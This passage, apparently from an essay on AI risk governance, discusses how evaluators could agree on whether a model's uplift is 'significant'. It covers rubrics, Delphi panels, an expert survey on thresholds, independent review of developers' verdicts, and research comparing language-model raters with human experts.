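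Evaluators who disagree would at least know what they disagree about. Intelligence agencies may have evidence on the number of attempts, and elected officials can debate how many deaths are tolerable. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a trial size that depends on the smallest uplift considered worrying, and a calculation like this could provide a reason for choosing that threshold.

The resulting threshold may, however, be too small to measure. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.02% with the usual 80% power would take almost 19 million people in each group. In that case, a trial of realistic size could show that a model was dangerous, but not that its uplift was below the threshold.

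### Worked examples, rubrics and training

Some disagreement arises because raters do not know what a scale means. In *Grant Peer Review* (2015), Sattler, McKnight, Naney and Mathis studied 75 public health professors, some of whom watched a training video about the scale that the US National Institutes of Health uses to score research proposals. Those who watched it agreed more with each other than those who did not, and their scores were closer to the scale's definitions. Experienced reviewers improved too, which suggests that they had understood the scale less well than people usually assume.

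Training does not always make judgements more consistent. In a randomised trial published by David Cook and colleagues in 2009, a half-day workshop did not measurably improve agreement among doctors rating trainees' clinical skills. Training may have helped the grant reviewers more because they had official definitions to learn, whereas the doctors had to judge complicated behaviour with fewer fixed reference points. Judging whether uplift is "significant" currently looks more like the doctors' task.

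Jonsson and Svingby (2007), in *The use of scoring rubrics*, reviewed 75 education studies and concluded that rubrics, which list the criteria for each score, can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are specific to the task and come with examples or rater training. A rubric alone did not make the scores valid. In Koref and colleagues' work on Czech judgments, however, extra examples and flowcharts helped only modestly with the hardest categories.

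Instructions on interpretation can reduce disagreement between language models too. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged whether AI responses complied with each of 56 rules. They disagreed on many of the rules, but disagreed less once the researchers added guidance on how to interpret them. However, if everyone reads a rule literally, they may agree on a result that defeats its purpose.

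An industry body could publish a casebook of results from uplift trials, with an agreed verdict and reasons for each. One entry might describe a rise from 5% to 15% on a six-hour planning task and explain why a panel thought it significant. New evaluators could practise on the cases before seeing the verdicts. The casebook would need frequent updates as models and baselines changed, and the people who wrote it would strongly influence where everyone else set the cut-off.

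Detailed scoring also makes disagreements easier to find. Stelling and colleagues published a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of their 780 combinations of developer and criterion. They acknowledge that the scoring is still subjective, but a developer can dispute a particular judgement instead of a single grade.

### Independent estimates, feedback and revision

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, gives experts the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree with the most senior person. Experts first write down their estimates and reasons separately. A coordinator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the experts revise their own, often over several rounds. The group's result is usually the median of the final estimates.

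Suppose five experts estimate how many times more likely an attacker is to succeed with a model than without it, and answer 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 2 and 6. The written reasons show that the last expert was estimating the time saved instead of the chance of success, so she changes her answer to 1.8. The median is still 1.6, but the highest estimate has fallen from 6 to 2. In another case, she might have noticed a danger that the others had missed, and they would have raised their estimates.

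*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on the Delphi method. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual judgements in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. This evidence on accuracy is more valuable than evidence of convergence, since experts could move towards the median just to avoid standing out.

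Researchers have started using the method to estimate uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps. In a Delphi study, experts estimated how a given benchmark score would affect quantities such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. The researchers also asked language models to play the part of experts, then combined the estimates in a simulation. This produces a range for the uplift, but someone still has to decide how much uplift is too much.

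Discussion does not always produce agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people with opposing views to look for the sources of their disagreement. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. Neither moved substantially towards the other. This was an open exchange of arguments rather than a Delphi study, and the question was much broader than whether one model crosses a threshold. But if experts disagree this deeply, a five-person panel's verdict may depend on which group has the majority.

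### What experts want from thresholds

A survey by researchers at GovAI, the OECD and Oxford University shows which of these methods experts might accept (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The researchers invited 379 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some questions.

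| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Thresholds can be subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
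| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts strongly supported outside verification but were lukewarm about making thresholds numerical, with 32% neither agreeing nor disagreeing. These views are compatible if verification means that an outsider can inspect the evidence and reasoning, but the outsider may still reach a different verdict. Schuett and colleagues attribute the neutral score for strict decision rules mainly to the unreliability of current methods for estimating risk.

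The experts were most divided on whether any thresholds should depend on training compute. Those from the private sector tended to oppose using compute to select models for further scrutiny (average −0.17), while the others supported it (average 0.79). The experts also disagreed about whether capability thresholds should determine when to pause development, and whether models that anyone can download need separate thresholds.

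That comparison between sectors may rest on very few people. For the survey's largest differences, all the private-sector averages are multiples of one-twelfth, and the other sectors' averages are multiples of one thirty-third. This suggests groups of only 12 and 33 people.

The survey also shows how a vague word can produce apparent agreement. The statement that thresholds should be "future-proof" was among the most popular, with an average of 1.47. Schuett and colleagues note that the term could mean either that thresholds should withstand technological change or that developers should update them frequently, so respondents who wanted opposite things could both have strongly agreed.

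### A second decision by outsiders

An outside review could measure consistency directly if the reviewers decided the same question from the same evidence before learning the developer's verdict. No AI developer appears to have published such a review.

METR came closest in 2026, when it questioned Anthropic's finding on the automated research threshold, but its reviewers already knew Anthropic's conclusion.

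Developers could give two teams the same anonymised files, starting with those for old models, whose test results are less sensitive. They could then publish how often the teams agreed that a model met the threshold and how often they agreed that it didn't. They could also change a single figure, such as an uplift ratio of 1.5, 2 or 3, in different copies of the same file to find out at what point each team's judgement changes. The 1974 sentencing study used a similar technique. The main drawbacks would be the expert time required and the risk of disclosing dangerous details, even from old tests.

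An outside team can check a decision more easily if someone inside the company has already recorded how it was made. But seven of the twelve developer frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

### Language models as raters

A language model can apply the same rubric to thousands of cases at little cost, and on some legal questions it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three law-trained annotators 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the opinion treats law as connected to morality. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.474. The leading models agreed with the annotators almost as often.

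The models could also answer "unknown" or "hard to say". Every model gave these answers more often when one annotator disagreed with the other two than when all three agreed. The models gave them most often when all three annotators disagreed with one another.

Results from smaller studies are more mixed. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model with legal experts on 50 appeal cases and found a kappa of 0.452 for one of its measures. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), models rated sentencing factors from 200 cases, and the best model came close to the agreement among three legal experts. But *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found only fair agreement between models and one expert on 30 documents, and the models often disagreed with each other about the same document. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a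 model's grades for a Polish legal examination differed substantially from the human assessments.

A language model may rank cases much as people do but set the threshold in a different place. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a language model and a human team, made up of a legal expert and two student assistants, scored the same 323 answers from 15 AI systems. They ranked the systems very similarly, with a correlation of 0.88. But the human team rated 41.8% of the answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while the model rated only 8.8% as useful. If "useful" were a legal threshold, the model would have rejected about four out of five answers that the human team thought met it.

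Strictness also varies between models. In Raina and colleagues' study of human rights cases, Claude Opus 4.7 rated conciseness about half a point below the law students' average on a five-point scale, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rated it almost half a point above. A regulator that chose one of these models as its rater would also be choosing a cut-off, perhaps without realising it.

Models can also make a standard look more settled than it is. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about legally reasonable amounts. About half the people gave a reasonable amount, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers were broadly similar to the human ones but varied less on most questions. For example, most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs.

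Some differences were large. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, while the models' median answer was 90 days. For how long employers could stop former staff from working for competitors, the models' answer was 12 months, compared with 6 for people. Overall, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. The researchers told the models to give a number without reasoning, so models given a full case file might answer differently.

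Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that the deeper problem is the false appearance of a single answer. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe what happens when a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the debate through which people would normally decide its meaning. In one of their examples, an American judge, Kevin Newsom, asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. Depending on the prompt, a model might answer yes or no, each time with a tidy explanation. A judge who chooses between the meanings has to give reasons that others can challenge on appeal.

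On this view, making models agree could worsen the problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that a panel of models disagreed in 85% of scenarios when applying a rule about what benefits humanity. They see this as a sign that the rule leaves a moral choice open. If engineers treated the disagreement as an error and adjusted the models until they agreed, the models would be making that choice without any public debate.

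Their paper makes a conceptual argument, and they accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful. Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that models' answers do not always hide disagreement, at least when "hard to say" is one of the options. Much may therefore depend on how evaluators ask the question, because a model that can only answer yes or no on significant uplift cannot report that a case is borderline.

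Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a method in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people responsible for the policy, who can decide it and perhaps clarify the text. An AI developer could do the same with "significantly help". If the model found significant uplift under only six of ten paraphrases, a person would decide the case. The method would not detect a model that used the same unusual cut-off every time, so evaluators would still have to compare the model's verdicts with human ones.
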